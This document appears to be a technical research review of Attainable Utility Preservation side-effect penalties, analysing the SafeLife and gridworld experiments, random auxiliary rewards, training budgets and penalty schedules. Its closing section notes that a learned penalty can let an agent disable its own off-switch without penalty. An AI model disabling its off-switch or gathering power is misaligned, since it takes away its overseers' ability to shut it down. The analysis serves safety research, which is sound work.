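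| Cell-change penalty with a stepwise baseline | the baseline is enough | none published |

The sweep over encoder sizes can't replace these controls. Larger encodings mostly had more side effects, but their rewards were also harder to learn. One reviewer objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of the encoding from that of the approximation error.

### The penalty as a teaching aid

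Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra reward that helps an agent learn its task faster. Designing one usually requires knowing the task, so it would be remarkable if an arbitrary penalty had this effect. In append-still-easy, PPO took about 2 million steps to reach its final level of reward. The AUP agent started on the task 1.1 million steps late and had caught up by step 2.5 million, after only 1.4 million steps of practice. It started with untrained weights, so its policy had not benefited from training in the earlier stages.

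The game's rules may explain this. In an append task, the agent loses 3 points whenever one of its own cells in the blue squares dies. Early in training, it acts almost at random and keeps ruining what it has built. A penalty on unnecessary change would protect the agent's own work as well as the green patterns. The benefit should be smaller in prune tasks, where the agent is rewarded for destroying things and has no work of its own to protect. This explanation fits the faster learning in append-still-easy and append-spawn and the equal reward in prune-still-easy, but not the lower reward in append-still.

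Shaping could explain why AUP's reward held up, but it poorly explains why side effects fell. If faster learning were enough to reduce side effects, PPO should also have kept getting safer as it improved, but Wainwright and Eckersley found that it stopped getting safer early on.

If shaping does occur, it affects what we can conclude about whether safety reduces performance. Wainwright and Eckersley found a trade-off between the two with their cell-change penalty. Turner and colleagues reply that this trade-off may hold for optimal policies but need not hold for learned ones, which still make mistakes that training could remove. On that view, AUP earned 11% more reward in append-spawn because PPO had room to improve. With a better learner, an agent trained without the penalty might earn more than AUP, and the penalty would then reduce reward.

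### New levels and later work

Turner and colleagues evaluated every agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, which were also used to train the encoder and the Q-network. Under Partnership on AI's benchmark rules, by contrast, an agent sees each training level only once and is then tested on 100 fixed levels, with ten attempts at each. The main results therefore don't show whether the penalty would work in levels the Q-network had never seen. In the sweep, side effects tended to rise as the number of training levels grew.

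The researchers chose their settings on append-still-easy and then used them on the other tasks, changing only the length or arrangement of training. So the best result, 27.8%, comes from the task used to tune the method. The other three results, which average 59% of PPO's side effects, are better estimates of how AUP would do on a new task. The study also hardly tested AUP on damage the agent can't see, because the agent's 25 × 25 view covers nearly all of a standard 26 × 26 benchmark level. In a note added to his 2020 post in 2021, Turner expected more trouble with effects far from the agent, which may not change its auxiliary values.

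One NeurIPS reviewer considered the paper only a proof of concept that AUP can scale, but still a very significant contribution. Turner and colleagues ran the experiments only once and have released their code. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a rerun.

Later work has not addressed the question directly. In October 2020, Miret and colleagues trained agents in SafeLife and tested them on 100 levels that were not part of training, a test that AUP lacks. But their method trains a separate safety agent directly on SafeLife's side-effect signal, then penalizes the main agent when its action probabilities differ greatly from the safety agent's. They compared this method with a penalty based on the same signal, but not with AUP. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returned to two of the small gridworlds, Options and Damage. It gave the agent a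 randomly drawn goal partway through the episode, and AUP tended to leave the agent better placed to pursue that goal than training without a penalty did, though not for every goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents the AUP penalty in its 2019 form, with the scale term that the SafeLife version had dropped.

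## How do randomly generated auxiliary rewards change what is penalized?

With random auxiliary rewards, AUP penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue goals that the designer did not choose individually. The designer still chooses how the goals are generated, which determines which kinds of damage can affect the penalty and how hard the values are to learn. In the gridworlds, increasing the number of random goals improved the penalty. In SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

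### Why a random goal can stand in for the right one

In 2019, Turner and colleagues drew the idea from everyday experience. Going hiking makes it take longer to reach the airport, although the two goals are unrelated. They asked whether optimal values for many reward functions are correlated in this way. If so, an action that leaves a few arbitrary goals as achievable as before will probably do the same for the right goal.

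Suppose a robot is in the hall of a house, and the hall's only door leads to nine other rooms. Each random reward assigns every room, including the hall, a number between 0 and 1, which the robot collects at each step it spends there. If we ignore walking time, the robot's best strategy is to stay in the room with the highest number, which averages 10/11, or about 0.91. If the robot jams the door shut from the inside, it can only collect the hall's number, which averages 0.5. Jamming the door therefore reduces how much the robot can collect under nine out of ten random rewards, all except those whose best room is the hall. If the right reward also depends on which room the robot is in, almost any random reward is useful as a warning.

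Breaking a vase in the hall changes none of these rewards' values, because none of them depends on the vase. Adding a thousand more rewards of the same kind wouldn't help. Their values still rise and fall together when the door jams, but a correlation among the sampled rewards is useful only if the right reward shares it. If the right reward depends on the vase, breaking the vase can make that reward's value collapse while the sampled rewards' values stay the same.

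The designer could instead draw a number for each of the 20 combinations of room and vase condition (intact or broken). Breaking the vase then puts half of these states out of reach, so a random reward has a 50% chance of losing its best state. In general, if damage removes a fraction f of the reachable states, the chance that n independent rewards all keep their best state, and so miss the damage, is (1 − f)ⁿ. With five rewards, this chance is about 3% for the broken vase but 95% for damage that removes only 1% of the states. With 30 rewards, the chance of missing that smaller damage is still 74%.

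This is probably why five random rewards were enough in Options, the gridworld with the crate, although Turner later wrote that the agent needed more than five to avoid the side effect consistently. Turner and colleagues argued that if optimal values were uncorrelated, they would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before one resembled "don't have side effects". Once the crate is stuck, the agent can't reach most of the level's states, so it can obtain less value under most random rewards. Optimal values are correlated, but perhaps only because all the rewards depend on the same set of reachable states.

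In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner considers the interpretation that AUP approximately preserves access to states. He reasons that an agent would then need more auxiliary rewards as the number of states grows. The Options level fits this, since it had significantly more states than the other levels and its performance dropped the most when he used fewer rewards. But a single auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife, which he takes as strong evidence that AUP isn't really about preserving access to states.

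That conclusion seems too strong. The chance of missing the damage depends on the fraction of states lost, not the total number of states, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country. The SafeLife experiments also used a different kind of random reward, so they didn't test what would happen if every state had its own random reward.

### Three ways to draw a reward

| Method | What can change the reward | How hard its values are to learn |
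|---|---|---|
| Independent number for every state | any difference between states | very hard beyond small gridworlds |
| Random projection of a shrunken image | anything that changes the brightness of the image | easier, because similar images get similar rewards |
| Function of an autoencoder's output | whatever the encoder has kept | easiest if the encoder's output is simple |

Drawing an independent random reward for every state gives the widest coverage, but it leaves no pattern for a neural network to learn, because knowing the rewards of a million states doesn't help predict the next one. As Turner points out, any of the millions of states in a SafeLife level could be the best one under such a reward function, and the agent would have to find it.

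This method might not work in SafeLife even with exact values. If the agent can reach and stay in N states, the highest of their random numbers averages N/(N + 1). Losing half the states lowers this average by 0.043 when N is 20, but by only 0.0005 when N is 2,000, because another state with a number close to 1 is nearly always available. At the 2019 discount factor of 0.996, a harmless step can change an optimal value by up to 0.4% of its maximum. With more than about 250 states, losing half of them lowers the value by less than that on average, again ignoring travel time. With more rewards, we could measure this small loss more precisely, but it wouldn't be any larger.

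For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues therefore computed rewards from the image, which has 350 × 350 pixels and three colour channels. They shrank the image by averaging neighbouring pixels and converted it to greyscale. The random-projection method then multiplies each pixel by a random weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results.

Because all the weights are positive, this reward mostly measures total brightness. If a bright spot disappears, the reward falls by half the spot's brightness on average, and the losses from several disappearances add up. If a spot moves, the reward changes by a third of its brightness on average, in either direction, so the effects of several moves partly cancel. The penalty should therefore respond more to patterns that die out than to patterns that shift. The penalty can't distinguish between two kinds of cell with the same brightness, even if people care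 about only one of them.

The autoencoder method compresses the image into Z numbers. When Z is 1, the encoder's output is the reward. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of the Z numbers, with random weights between 0 and 1. This gives the Q-network a simpler signal to learn, but training doesn't push the encoder to keep details that barely affect how well the decoder can rebuild the image. With only one number per image, almost all detail is lost. A reader raised this objection with Turner and colleagues, giving the example of an agent that kills one person in a crowded world. The encoder might not register the difference, so the penalty would be small. Turner replied that he didn't know enough about what the autoencoder was doing to make a prediction, except that he expected smaller changes to be harder to detect.

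### Random projections worked on one task

Turner and colleagues compared the projection and autoencoder methods on all four SafeLife tasks, with one auxiliary reward each.

| Task | Projection's reward | Projection's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | about the same as with the cell-change penalty, below AUP's | about the same as DQN's, which had no penalty |
| prune-still-easy | about the same as PPO's | about the same as PPO's |
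| append-still | slightly lower than AUP's | slightly more than AUP's |
| append-spawn | about the same as AUP's | 48% fewer than PPO's |

The append-spawn result surprised the researchers because the projection had done only moderately well on the other tasks. The paper contradicts itself here, because an earlier sentence in the same passage says that the projection agent did extremely poorly on append-spawn. That sentence is probably left over from the submitted version, in which the agent completely failed to learn the task. The paper's discussion section agrees with the better result. Even so, the projection went from complete failure to matching AUP between two versions of the experiment, so the experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the 48%.

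The other three results may understate what a projection can do. The paper lists a penalty weight of 0.001 for the projection agents and one that rose from 0.001 to 0.1 for the autoencoder agents. A projection adds up many pixels, so its values may be larger and need a smaller weight, but the listed settings don't show whether the two penalties were equally strong. The projection agents didn't improve in prune-still-easy, perhaps because their reward missed the damage or because the penalty was too weak to matter.

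### One auxiliary reward or eight?

Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards and the final penalty weight on append-still-easy. They averaged each result over three sets of eight levels, with five random seeds per set.

| Auxiliary rewards | Final λ | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (PPO) | – | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
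| 8 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With eight auxiliary rewards, side effects fell only because the agent achieved almost nothing. With four, it earned less than a third of PPO's reward and still caused 89% of PPO's side effects. A stronger penalty can't fully explain the four-reward result, because with one auxiliary reward and a λ of 0.5, the agent earned more than it did with four and caused about a quarter of the side effects. The penalty based on four auxiliary rewards seems to have been worse at distinguishing harmful actions from useful ones.

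As the paper describes this sweep, however, the extra rewards added no new goals. The number of rewards varied, but the encoder kept its default of one output, so every auxiliary reward was either that output or a positive multiple of it, and all of them had the same optimal policy. If the Q-values had been exact, extra rewards could have changed only the overall size of the penalty, not which actions it singled out. The sweep therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a wider range of goals would help in SafeLife. Whatever went wrong must have come from the separately trained Q-networks or from how the experiment was run.

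Poorly learned Q-networks could discourage the agent from acting, and more so as their number grows. Noise in the networks biases the penalty upward. Averaging over more networks doesn't remove this bias, but it makes unusually small penalties rarer. Suppose the agent can choose between two equally useful, harmless actions, and all errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With one network, the smaller of the two false penalties averages 0.72σ. With eight, it averages 0.98σ, because both penalties are closer to the mean of 1.13σ. An agent with one network can learn a path along which the errors happen to be small, and such paths are harder to find with eight. But an increase of about a third would stop an agent from acting only if it was already close to stopping, and the agent with one network earned 98% of PPO's reward.

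Occasional training failures are a less likely cause. If they were common enough to ruin nearly every set of eight networks, they would also have ruined many of the single-network runs.

A mismatch between the formula and the code could also be the cause. If the code summed the penalties instead of averaging them, two, four and eight rewards at λ = 0.1 would act roughly like one reward at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. That roughly fits the fall in task reward but not the 3.77 side effects with four rewards, since one reward had only 0.99 at λ = 0.5. Anyone can check this in the released code.

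The extra networks might also have left the agent less time to train on its task, which would explain why the agent with four rewards was both incompetent and careless. But the paper reports that the agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps in this sweep. Each network needs a million steps, so if the total had stayed at 5 million, four networks would have left 0.9 million steps for the task and eight would have left none. An untrained agent moves at random, which should cause more than 1.27 side effects.

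All the auxiliary rewards in the sweep were multiples of one another, so after rescaling, the networks should all give an action the same penalty. Any disagreement between them would directly measure learning error, and close agreement would rule out noise as the cause. To test whether more goals help, the researchers would need to repeat the sweep with a larger encoder, so that the rewards could differ, and keep the average penalty and the training time on the task constant.

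The difference between the Options and SafeLife results is also smaller than it looks, because the two environments measure success differently. Options has one side effect, which the agent either causes or avoids, so an agent with one random reward that detects the damage half the time would look unreliable. In SafeLife, one reward counts as doing well because it cut average damage roughly in half, which would not be enough by the standard used in Options.

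A small project suggests that using more auxiliary rewards does not necessarily increase side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, Saxena and Crowley trained agents on SafeLife's navigation levels with auxiliary rewards from networks with fixed random weights. One shared network learned the values of the task and auxiliary rewards together. The best (lowest) side-effect scores were 2.9, 2.8, 2 and 2 with one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards, compared with 5.2 for an ordinary DQN. Because these are best scores rather than averages, they are weak evidence about typical behaviour.

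### Larger encoders and more levels

Turner and colleagues also varied the encoder size and the number of training levels on append-still-easy, always with one auxiliary reward. Each table cell lists side effects first and task reward second. With unlimited levels, every episode uses a new level.

| Levels | PPO | Z = 1 | Z = 4 | Z = 16 | Z = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.52 / 32.1 | 2.91 / 35.4 | 2.49 / 25.6 |
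| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 3.41 / 30.7 | 4.25 / 28.1 | 3.95 / 27.9 |
| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.39 / 27.7 | 3.93 / 29.3 | 4.05 / 26.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 4.22 / 30.7 | 3.95 / 32.0 | 4.16 / 29.5 |

AUP had fewer side effects than PPO in every cell, but the difference was sometimes small. With 32 levels and Z = 64, it was less than 2%.

The smallest encoder had the fewest side effects in every row. With 16 or more levels, its agents also earned only 76–81% of PPO's reward, so they may have caused fewer side effects partly because they did less. The result with unlimited levels and Z = 16 is more encouraging, because side effects were 22% below PPO's and the reward was almost the same.

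Larger encoders mostly did worse, which is odd because an encoder that outputs more numbers should be able to keep more detail. Turner and colleagues think the resulting rewards are harder to learn, which would leave the Q-network less accurate. Their evidence is a set of learning curves for agents trained on the auxiliary rewards. They judge learning by the slope of each curve because the rewards have different scales. But the slope also depends on scale, and it measures how fast the agent got better at collecting the reward rather than the accuracy of the Q-values. A flat curve could also mean that the agent had little influence over the reward.

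Encoder size also affects the strength of the penalty, because the SafeLife version of AUP doesn't divide by a scale term. If the encoder's outputs varied independently by the same amount, a random weighted sum of 64 of them would vary about 4.6 times as much as a single output. At the same λ, that should make the agent more cautious, but side effects mostly rose with larger encoders. This is consistent with a less accurate penalty, though larger encoders may also have produced outputs that hardly varied.

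Adding levels made AUP worse as well. The submitted version attributed this to PPO generalizing poorly, but a NeurIPS reviewer objected that PPO's results barely changed. The published figures support the reviewer, since PPO earned between 31 and 34 regardless of the number of levels. In the final version, Turner and colleagues suggest that a single number can't represent many levels properly, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful. That fits the drop in reward at Z = 1. But the encoder was also trained on fewer images of each level, about 3,100 with 32 levels instead of 12,500 with eight, and the Q-network had the same million steps to cover all of them. More images and more steps per level would show whether the encoder was too small or had too little training.

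### Rewards chosen for a purpose, and RR's equal weights

A designer who knows something about the agent's environment can choose the auxiliary rewards instead of generating them randomly. Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019 to train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and to keep the Q-functions from all three tasks. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, AUP can use those Q-functions to penalize breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment. They speculated that a few somewhat relevant rewards would be enough to make an agent careful even when it can't observe the whole state.

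The agent's value estimates tend to be more accurate for relevant rewards, because it has already had a practical reason to learn them well. But relevant rewards can leave some side effects unpenalized. The three Q-functions would not protect a carpet unless one of the tasks depended on it, and choosing more tasks brings back some of the list-making that side-effect penalties were meant to avoid. A reward can also be relevant to the job but useless for the penalty, as in the SafeLife experiment that used the primary reward as the auxiliary one.

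RR doesn't use random rewards. In effect, it has one auxiliary reward for every state and weights them equally, as Krakovna and colleagues do with their possible future tasks. One NeurIPS reviewer considered it an advantage that reachability doesn't depend on a choice of auxiliary rewards. RR also stays sensitive in large worlds if the values are exact. Without discounting, breaking a vase that figures in half of all reachable states incurs a penalty of 0.5, whether there are 20 states or 2 million. With independent random rewards, the average loss shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows.

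Weighting all states equally is also a choice. Suppose a room contains a vase and a dial with 100 positions. Jamming the dial makes 99% of the states unreachable, and breaking the vase makes half of them unreachable. RR therefore penalizes jamming the dial almost twice as heavily, even if nobody uses the dial. If a random reward is drawn independently for each state, its highest-reward state is also more likely to become unreachable when the dial jams than when the vase breaks.

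### More goals or better estimates?

In the gridworlds, learning values for 30 auxiliary rewards took no more experience than learning them for one, because Q-learning can update them all from the same step, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary networks with PPO, which learns from the actions of the policy it is improving, so each reward needed its own million steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the need to compute auxiliary optimal Q-functions as one of the three main limitations of the original AUP.

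If the total number of training steps is fixed, each new reward leaves fewer steps for the others. Suppose n rewards share the steps equally, and the variance of each network's errors is inversely proportional to its share. Then the standard deviation of the errors and the false penalty for a harmless action both grow with √n. But the chance that every reward misses damage that removes half the states is (1/2)ⁿ, which falls as n grows.

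| Independent rewards | Chance that all miss the damage | False penalty relative to one reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3% | 2.2 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 5.5 |

The first few random rewards provide most of the benefit, while the drawbacks keep growing as more are added. Even 30 rewards would usually miss damage that removes only 1% of the states, and they would make the penalties for everything else far noisier. A reward chosen because it depends on the fragile object would help more than dozens of random ones.

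## How does the training budget change which actions are penalized?

With too little training, a side-effect penalty mainly reflects consequences a few steps away. It can then apply to an ordinary step but not to permanent damage. Correcting this takes much more training when the discount factor is higher. Which actions are penalized also depends on where the agent explored and how quickly its designers increased the penalty.

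### Values spread backwards one step at a time

Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor. The far end, ten steps away, gives an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the robot spends there. The robot can walk, do nothing, or shut a door that locks permanently and cuts off the far end. All Q-values start at zero, and a full update recalculates each one once from the previous round's values.

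The first full update gives a value only to the far end, the one place with any reward. The second reaches the square next to it, and each further update reaches one square more. At the robot's end, the no-op has no value until the twelfth update. Until then, doing nothing and locking the door look equally worthless, so locking the door carries no penalty. From the twelfth update on, the penalty after k updates (in the SafeLife form of AUP, before multiplying by λ) is

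$$\sum_{t=11}^{k-1}\gamma^t=\frac{\gamma^{11}-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Full updates | Step forward, γ = 0.97 | Lock door, γ = 0.97 | Step forward, γ = 0.996 | Lock door, γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 5.7 | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 16.6 | 0.96 | 34.6 |
| 152 | 0.74 | 23.5 | 0.96 | 103 |
| 1,150 | 0.74 | 23.8 | 0.96 | 237 |
| Exact values | 0.74 | 23.8 | 0.96 | 239 |

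After 11 updates, the robot is penalized for a step towards the far end but would not be penalized for locking the door to it. The penalty for the step has already reached its full size, because walking forward only brings the reward one step sooner. The penalty for locking the door grows with each further update, which adds another step of lost reward.

After k full updates, the penalty equals the exact penalty for an environment that ends after k steps. Starting every table entry at the same higher number wouldn't change the penalty, because the values of the no-op and the other action would contain the same leftover from the starting number, and subtracting one from the other would remove it.

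In the 2019 form of AUP, which divides by the no-op's value, the error is instead in the penalty for stepping forward. After 12 updates that penalty is 1.03λ, when it should be 0.03λ. The penalty for locking the door is exactly λ as soon as the no-op has any value, as is the penalty for ending an episode. An undertrained agent of this kind would avoid stepping forward as well as the damage.

### How much training is enough?

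If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Q-value after k full updates is too low by at most γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is γᵏ times the largest possible value. To bring this bound below 1% of the largest possible value, k has to exceed ln(0.01)/ln γ. That takes 152 full updates at γ = 0.97 (the SafeLife setting), 459 at 0.99, and about 1,150 at 0.996 (the default in the 2019 gridworlds).

A 1% error in the learned values matters more at high discount factors because the values can be larger. At a discount factor of 0.97, 1% of the maximum value is 0.33, but at 0.996 it is 2.5. A step that the robot can immediately undo changes the true value by at most 1, which is less than the error at 0.996. Getting the worst-case error below 1 takes 116 full updates at 0.97 and 1,378 at 0.996.

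Real agents don't make full updates. A Q-learning agent changes one entry in each table per step, and the order of its steps matters. If our robot always walked straight down the corridor, the value of the far end would move back only one square per trip. Wandering back and forth can move it faster. The SafeLife agents learned with PPO, which normally combines rewards from many future steps in each update. With the settings Turner and colleagues list, the weight on later steps falls by about 8% per step, so information probably travelled about a dozen steps at a time. The 152 updates therefore don't directly show how long a SafeLife network needs to train.

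### The best discount factor depends on the budget

Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor in their 2019 gridworlds. In Options, the level with the crate, the agent did best at about 0.996. It did worse as the discount factor approached 1, and they attribute this to the auxiliary values taking more experience to learn. At low discount factors, the penalty discouraged movement in general, because the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

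In the corridor with exact values, the 2019 form penalizes each step forward by λ(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 and the default λ of 0.67, that is about 0.07, so the penalty for five steps would exceed the 0.33 that an agent gets for finishing a gridworld level. At γ = 0.996, that would take more than 120 steps.

Reaching the same 1% accuracy with γ = 0.999 would take about 4,600 full updates, four times as many as with 0.996, but the agents in the sweep trained for a fixed schedule of a few thousand short episodes. If the paper's explanation is right, 0.996 was the best compromise for that amount of training in that level, and longer training would move the best value closer to 1. A designer who used 0.996 in a larger world without scaling up the training might get a much less effective penalty.

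Exact auxiliary values would have tested the explanation, because if it is correct, performance should then stop falling as γ approaches 1. In 2022, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* computed the auxiliary values for Options and Damage by policy iteration, which solves small worlds exactly and is therefore equivalent to an unlimited training budget. Its AUP agent avoided the side effect in both levels, but it used only one discount factor, 0.996. It also used 20 auxiliary rewards instead of 30, a different form of the penalty with a λ of 0.01, and episodes that continued after the agent reached the goal. Comparing its results with the 2019 results therefore can't measure the effect of the budget.

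### Learning the values alongside the policy

The 2019 gridworld agent learned its auxiliary values and its policy together, so the penalty for an action could change each time the agent tried it. The auxiliary values kept improving in the states the agent visited, but the agent's own Q-function could still contain penalties computed from earlier auxiliary values.

A penalty that was too high early in training can last a long time, because once the agent considers an action bad, it tries it again only by chance. In the last third of training, the agent took a random action on 20% of its steps. With five actions available, it would try each action it considers bad on about 4% of its visits to a state. By then, the auxiliary tables might be right while the agent is still acting on their values from much earlier.

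*Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, an early post on the method, reports that the agent was clingy in one configuration of the Sushi level, meaning that it interfered with changes it had not caused. Planning agents that used the learned auxiliary values consistently behaved well, which suggested a problem in the online learning process that was later confirmed. The auxiliary values were good enough, but the agent had not learned to act on them properly.

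*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also updates its auxiliary tables during policy training, with 30 random rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. Its policy is a neural network that learns from a buffer of 100,000 past steps. The agent computes the penalty when it stores a step and never recomputes it, so the network can keep learning from a wrong early penalty until newer steps replace that step in the buffer. The fully random phase lasts only 500 of 10,000 episodes, compared with two thirds of training in the 2019 study.

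This worked well in the simplest level, where the agent could smash a vat of water to shorten its route. With the side-effect penalty, 99.5% of vats survived, compared with 3.8% without it. In a level with a C-shaped arrangement of vats, the penalty raised survival only from 50% to 67%. Each result is an average over six runs, so 67% would result if two runs learned to spare every vat and four still smashed half of them. Stale penalties might explain such a split, but the penalty could also have been too weak to make the agent take the longer detour.

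### Freezing the values first

In SafeLife, the frozen auxiliary network gave the agent a stable reward to learn from, with no leftover penalties from older networks. But that network was trained on a million steps from a different policy, which was being trained to maximize the encoder's output. As the task agent got better at its task, it probably spent more time in situations that were rare or absent in that training data, where the penalties were extrapolations.

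The auxiliary policy may also have explored less than the task policy. PPO agents usually receive a small bonus for keeping their choice of action random. Turner and colleagues set the weight on this bonus to 0.01 for auxiliary training and 0.1 for the task. The two rewards have different scales, so the smaller weight does not prove that the auxiliary policy became predictable sooner. If it did, it would have stopped trying most actions in most situations and learned little more about them, because PPO learns about an action mainly by taking it.

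Errors in the no-op's value matter most because each one changes the penalties of all eight other actions in that state. A policy that chose uniformly among SafeLife's nine actions would take the no-op about 111,000 times in a million steps. But if the no-op rarely increased the encoder's output, the auxiliary policy would learn to avoid it, leaving the network little data for estimating its value.

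For append-spawn, the researchers trained the encoder and the auxiliary network on levels from both append-spawn and append-still-easy, because the agent practised on append-still-easy first. The training therefore covered both kinds of level the agent would encounter, but the million steps had to be split between them.

Freezing the auxiliary values doesn't guarantee more consistent results either, as the future-task experiments showed. Turner and colleagues suggest off-policy learning, in which an agent can learn about one goal from experience it gathered while pursuing another. Training could then continue to update the auxiliary values using the task agent's experience, but the penalty would again change as they did.

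### What random exploration covers

Random movement can be enough to learn a route in a gridworld because Q-learning can combine pieces of different episodes. A random agent with five actions has a 1 in 390,625 chance of beginning an episode with a particular sequence of eight moves, so it would almost certainly never do so in 4,000 episodes. But to learn that route, it only needs to have made each of the eight moves at some point.

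In SafeLife, random exploration also determines the auxiliary reward. Eight levels share the encoder's 100,000 random steps, so each level gets about a dozen episodes if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Four of the nine actions are moves, so a random agent makes about 440 moves per episode. If no walls get in the way, it typically ends up about 20 squares from where it started. Since a level is 26 squares wide, the agent sees nearly all of it.

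The random agent can see every part of the map without seeing every kind of situation. Four of its nine actions create or destroy cells, so it attempts about 440 random edits per episode, and most of the images will show a level it has already damaged. Few will show a finished pattern in the blue squares next to intact green cells, which a careful and competent agent should produce. The encoder may therefore represent damaged levels well and tidy ones badly. Recording some images from a partly trained task agent would be an easy way to check.

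### Why the penalty has to grow slowly

An agent that faces a strong penalty from its first step gains little by acting. It hasn't yet learned to earn the task reward, and nearly every action it tries is penalized, if only because the value estimates are noisy. The no-op is never penalized, so PPO makes it more likely. The agent then acts less and becomes even less likely to find actions whose reward exceeds their penalty. It can get stuck doing nothing even if a policy that does the task safely would earn much more.

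Turner and colleagues avoided this by raising λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 during task training. The agent first learned the task while the penalty was small, and then had time to find less destructive ways of doing it. In append-still-easy, the AUP agent reached PPO's reward after 1.4 million steps of practice, when λ was about 0.037. Because λ reached 0.1 only at the end, the final policy had almost no training at that strength. More steps at λ = 0.1 might have reduced side effects further or made the agent give up part of its task.

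The 2019 gridworld agent used a λ of 0.67 from the start. It didn't need a schedule for λ because it acted randomly for its first 4,000 episodes regardless of the penalties, and Q-learning can learn the value of a good route from random behaviour.

In the SafeLife sweep, λ increased linearly over the 3.9 million steps of task training, so a higher final λ also meant a faster rise. The second column below is calculated from this linear increase.

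| Final λ | Steps until λ passes 0.1 | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 million | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 770,000 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 390,000 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 77,000 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

(The paper gives the starting λ as 0.01 in one place and 0.001 in another, which makes little difference to these figures.)

With a final λ of 5, λ passed the default schedule's maximum after 77,000 steps, long before the agent could have learned the task, and the agent stopped moving. Standing still may be the best policy at that penalty strength, or the agent may never have had a chance to learn a better one. Training an agent to the end of the default schedule and then raising λ very slowly to 0.5 or 1 could separate the two explanations. If the agent kept earning reward, the sweep's low rewards would be mostly due to raising λ too quickly.

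### The cost of more training

An AUP run in SafeLife took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for PPO, 7.5 for AUP with a random projection and 16 for DQN. AUP and PPO had the same total number of steps, so AUP's extra 2 GPU-hours came from preprocessing. The auxiliary networks learned from rendered images of the game, while the task agents used SafeLife's compact internal state. The difference of half a GPU-hour between AUP and its projection variant suggests that the autoencoder used a small part of the compute.

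PPO takes 6 hours to train for 5 million steps, or 1.2 hours per million. Doubling the auxiliary budget would therefore add at least 1.2 hours to a run, and training seven more auxiliary networks would add at least 8.4 hours, more than doubling its length. Turner and colleagues warn that training auxiliary networks separately may take a lot of compute.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have published

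As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied only the amount of auxiliary training and measured the resulting penalties. The 2019 paper plots performance during training, averaged over 50 trials, but the policy and the auxiliary values were improving at the same time, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of auxiliary training. Turner's 2022 thesis repeats the discount sweep and its explanation. The considerate self-imagination study varied the weights on its penalty and its empathy reward but kept the training length fixed.

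A gridworld version would need little compute. Researchers could save copies of the auxiliary tables after, say, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 episodes of random movement, and compute the exact values by policy iteration. For every state and action, they would record the learned penalty, the exact penalty, and the separate errors in the values of the action and the no-op. They could then group the actions by whether the agent can undo them and by how many steps pass before the loss takes effect. The most useful measure might be the share of irreversible actions penalized less than a typical harmless step.

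The second half would train a new agent with each frozen set of tables, using the same number of steps and adjusting λ to keep the average penalty equal. Without that adjustment, an agent could look safer only because its penalties had grown. The corridor suggests that penalties for movement would settle first and penalties for slow, permanent damage last. If so, agents trained with tables frozen early would hesitate over harmless steps and still push the crate into the corner.

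Computing exact values is infeasible in SafeLife, but researchers could train one auxiliary network for 10 million steps, in about 12 GPU-hours at PPO's rate, and save copies during training. To check a copy, they could duplicate a level, take the action in one duplicate and the no-op in the other, let the auxiliary policy continue in both, and compare the rewards it collects. Averaging over many repetitions gives the true difference for that policy, though a better policy might have recovered more of the lost reward.

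## Do learned penalties still catch actions that increase the agent's power?

Learned penalties catch some gains in power and miss others, and more accurate values don't always help. Poor value estimates can let an agent acquire a powerful tool without penalty, but an agent can also escape the penalty for disabling its own off-switch because its estimates are accurate. The main off-switch tests date from 2019 and used small gridworlds with values stored in tables. The SafeLife experiments can't show whether penalties catch gains in power, because SafeLife has no off-switch and its hidden score counts only damage to green patterns.

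### Power as average optimal value

In his 2022 thesis, Turner defines the power of a state as the average optimal value the agent can get from there, over a whole distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps power between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range.

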